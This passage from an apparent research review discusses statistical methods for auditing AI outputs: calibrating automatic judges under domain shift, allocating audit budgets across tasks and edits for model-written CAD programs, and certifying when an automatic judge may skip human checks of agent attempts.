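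A better Brier score didn't guarantee better decisions. In one test, the judge's user accepted answers with a score of at least 0.5, and each abstention counted as a loss of 0.5. Platt scaling fitted on the other domains lowered many scores below this threshold. The share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the average loss rose from 0.507 to 0.728. If a hospital plans to use the scores to decide which answers staff see, the test should measure the results of those decisions.

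### Why importance weighting failed

Afrin and Shihab also tried to correct Platt scaling with importance weights. If estimated weights don't help, the domains may not overlap, the estimates may be poor, the sample may be too small, or the shift may be conditional. Afrin and Shihab used artificial shifts to distinguish these explanations.

In the positive control, answers scored below the median were right 75% of the time and those above it only 25% of the time. The source contained mostly high scores and the target mostly low ones. The researchers required Platt scaling to have a slope of at least zero, so it can't give higher scores lower probabilities and can do little better than assign every answer roughly the average accuracy. The unweighted version learns the source's average, which is too low for the target. Weighting should correct this. The table gives the Brier scores.

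| Shift | Plain Platt | Estimated correction | Exact correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, positive control | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Mild covariate shift | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Label shift | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Conditional shift | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |
| Real change of domain | 0.362 | 0.362 | unknown |

The weights worked in the positive control, so a programming mistake is unlikely. For label shift, the researchers instead corrected for the changed frequency of right answers. As expected, no weighting helped under conditional shift.

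The real domains hardly overlapped in their word counts. After the researchers capped the largest weights, the weights were nearly equal, so weighting changed almost nothing. The effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24, which here probably means that every source question looked about equally unlike the target, although a value that high would normally be a good sign. The lack of overlap can explain the failure, but it doesn't rule out conditional shift as a second problem. The label-shift correction made the real transfers worse, harming 49% of them, although it had helped in its own control.

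The small samples limit all these results. With 40 questions per domain, each transfer's score depends on 24 answers and is very noisy. Repeating the split ten times gave correlations between 0.21 and 0.45 for the first set of answers and between −0.08 and 0.20 for the second. The models that wrote the answers had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so stronger systems might make different kinds of mistakes.

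Two domains, summarization and a test of common misconceptions, also lacked exact labels. The researchers measured word overlap with a reference answer and used a small model to judge the borderline cases, which included 65% of the summaries. The correlation was 0.29 without these domains, so they don't explain the weak result. The certificate can only reject an adjustment, so even a much larger sample wouldn't allow it to approve one.

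### When a more thorough audit is less accurate

An auditor with a fixed budget can check a few cases in depth or many cases quickly. *DepthBenchCAD* (Yang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this choice on computer-aided design (CAD) programs that five language models wrote to generate mechanical parts such as brackets and pulleys. A program should still work when an engineer changes a dimension, so the researchers tested each one with 16 edits.

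They first ran all 16 edits on every program, then hid the results and replayed smaller audits. An audit covers q design tasks, g programs per task and k edits per program. The variance of its estimated failure rate is

σ_T²/q + σ_G²/(qg) + (1/k − 1/16) · σ_E²/(qg),

where σ_T² measures differences between tasks, σ_G² differences between programs for the same task, and σ_E² differences between edits of the same program. Testing all 16 edits reduces the last term to zero but leaves the other two.

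Each audit had a budget of 1,024 units. An edit used one unit, as did a new program from GPT-4.1 mini, while a new program from Gemini 3.1 Pro used 16. The last column shows the published errors converted to percentage points.

| Model | Edits per program | Tasks | Programs in total | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4 | 46 | 184 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 16 | 48 | 48 | 1.27 |
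| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 46 | 46 | 3.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 30 | 30 | 2.29 |

Using more edits to check each program raised the mean squared error by 69% for GPT-4.1 mini and lowered it by 58% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-4.1 mini's programs were cheap, so the money spent on extra edits could have bought many more programs. Gemini's programs were expensive and their results varied more between edits, so it made sense to use more edits on each one.

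Yang and colleagues estimated variances and resource use on separate tasks to predict which models would benefit from deeper checks. They got the direction of the effect right in nine of ten comparisons, and in all ten when they repeated the measurements on a second set of task types. But the full measurements took two to nearly six times the resources of the audit itself. Even ignoring those extra resources, choosing a plan for each model gave a slightly larger average error than always testing all 16 edits. An auditor who will evaluate a model only once would probably do better with a sensible fixed plan.

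The replay also shows why the calculation should account for groups of related cases. When it treated programs for the same task as independent, 95% intervals contained the true rate only 91.8% of the time. Allowing for the shared tasks raised this to 95.3% on the same data.

These replays treated an automatic judge's labels as the truth. Two experts checked 800 of its results, and their labels suggest that the judge underestimated the failure rate by 2.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The error for Claude is larger than the typical sampling error of 2.9 points in the deepest audit.

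### Tests of complete audits

Few studies seem to test a complete deployment audit by giving it labels from a new domain and checking whether its verdict is correct for that domain. Pouget and colleagues compare their filter's verdicts with true accuracy, but the filter uses no labels from the new domain. The closest example may be *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026).

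Gan and colleagues ask how many of an AI agent's attempts at a task an automatic judge can mark as failures without a human check. They use a certificate that limits the share of attempts marked as failures that actually succeeded. Their data were seven collections of attempts at web browsing, software repair and other tasks. They set the judge's threshold on some tasks and tested the certificate on others.

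Several attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together, which violates the independence assumption of the ordinary exact bound. On one web collection, that bound allowed the judge to decide 98% of cases at an error tolerance of 20%. When the researchers resampled whole tasks, the error rate exceeded the tolerance in 17.5% of the resamples. This suggests that the bound was overconfident, but the 17.5% is not a measured false-acceptance rate, because the collection's true error rate is unknown. In simulations where the true error rate was known, including one designed to resemble this collection, the ordinary bound kept false acceptances within its stated limit.

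Gan and colleagues propose a certificate called TASKBOOT, which resamples whole tasks and accepts a threshold only if the error rate stays within the tolerance in nearly all resamples. The resampling check closely resembles this rule, so it favours TASKBOOT. The simulations provide stronger support, since TASKBOOT broke its guarantee in at most 1% of trials, even with only 20 tasks. Alternatives with exact guarantees for grouped data certified nothing on any of the seven real collections.

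Every TASKBOOT certificate also held on the unseen tasks. At a tolerance of 10%, for example, the measured error was about 3% on one web collection and 1% on the tool-use collection. But only four certified collections had at least 20 test tasks, the minimum for which the simulations support the method. Three of those four concern the web, and even if all four were independent domains, zero failures would still leave a 95% upper bound of 53% on the failure rate in new domains.
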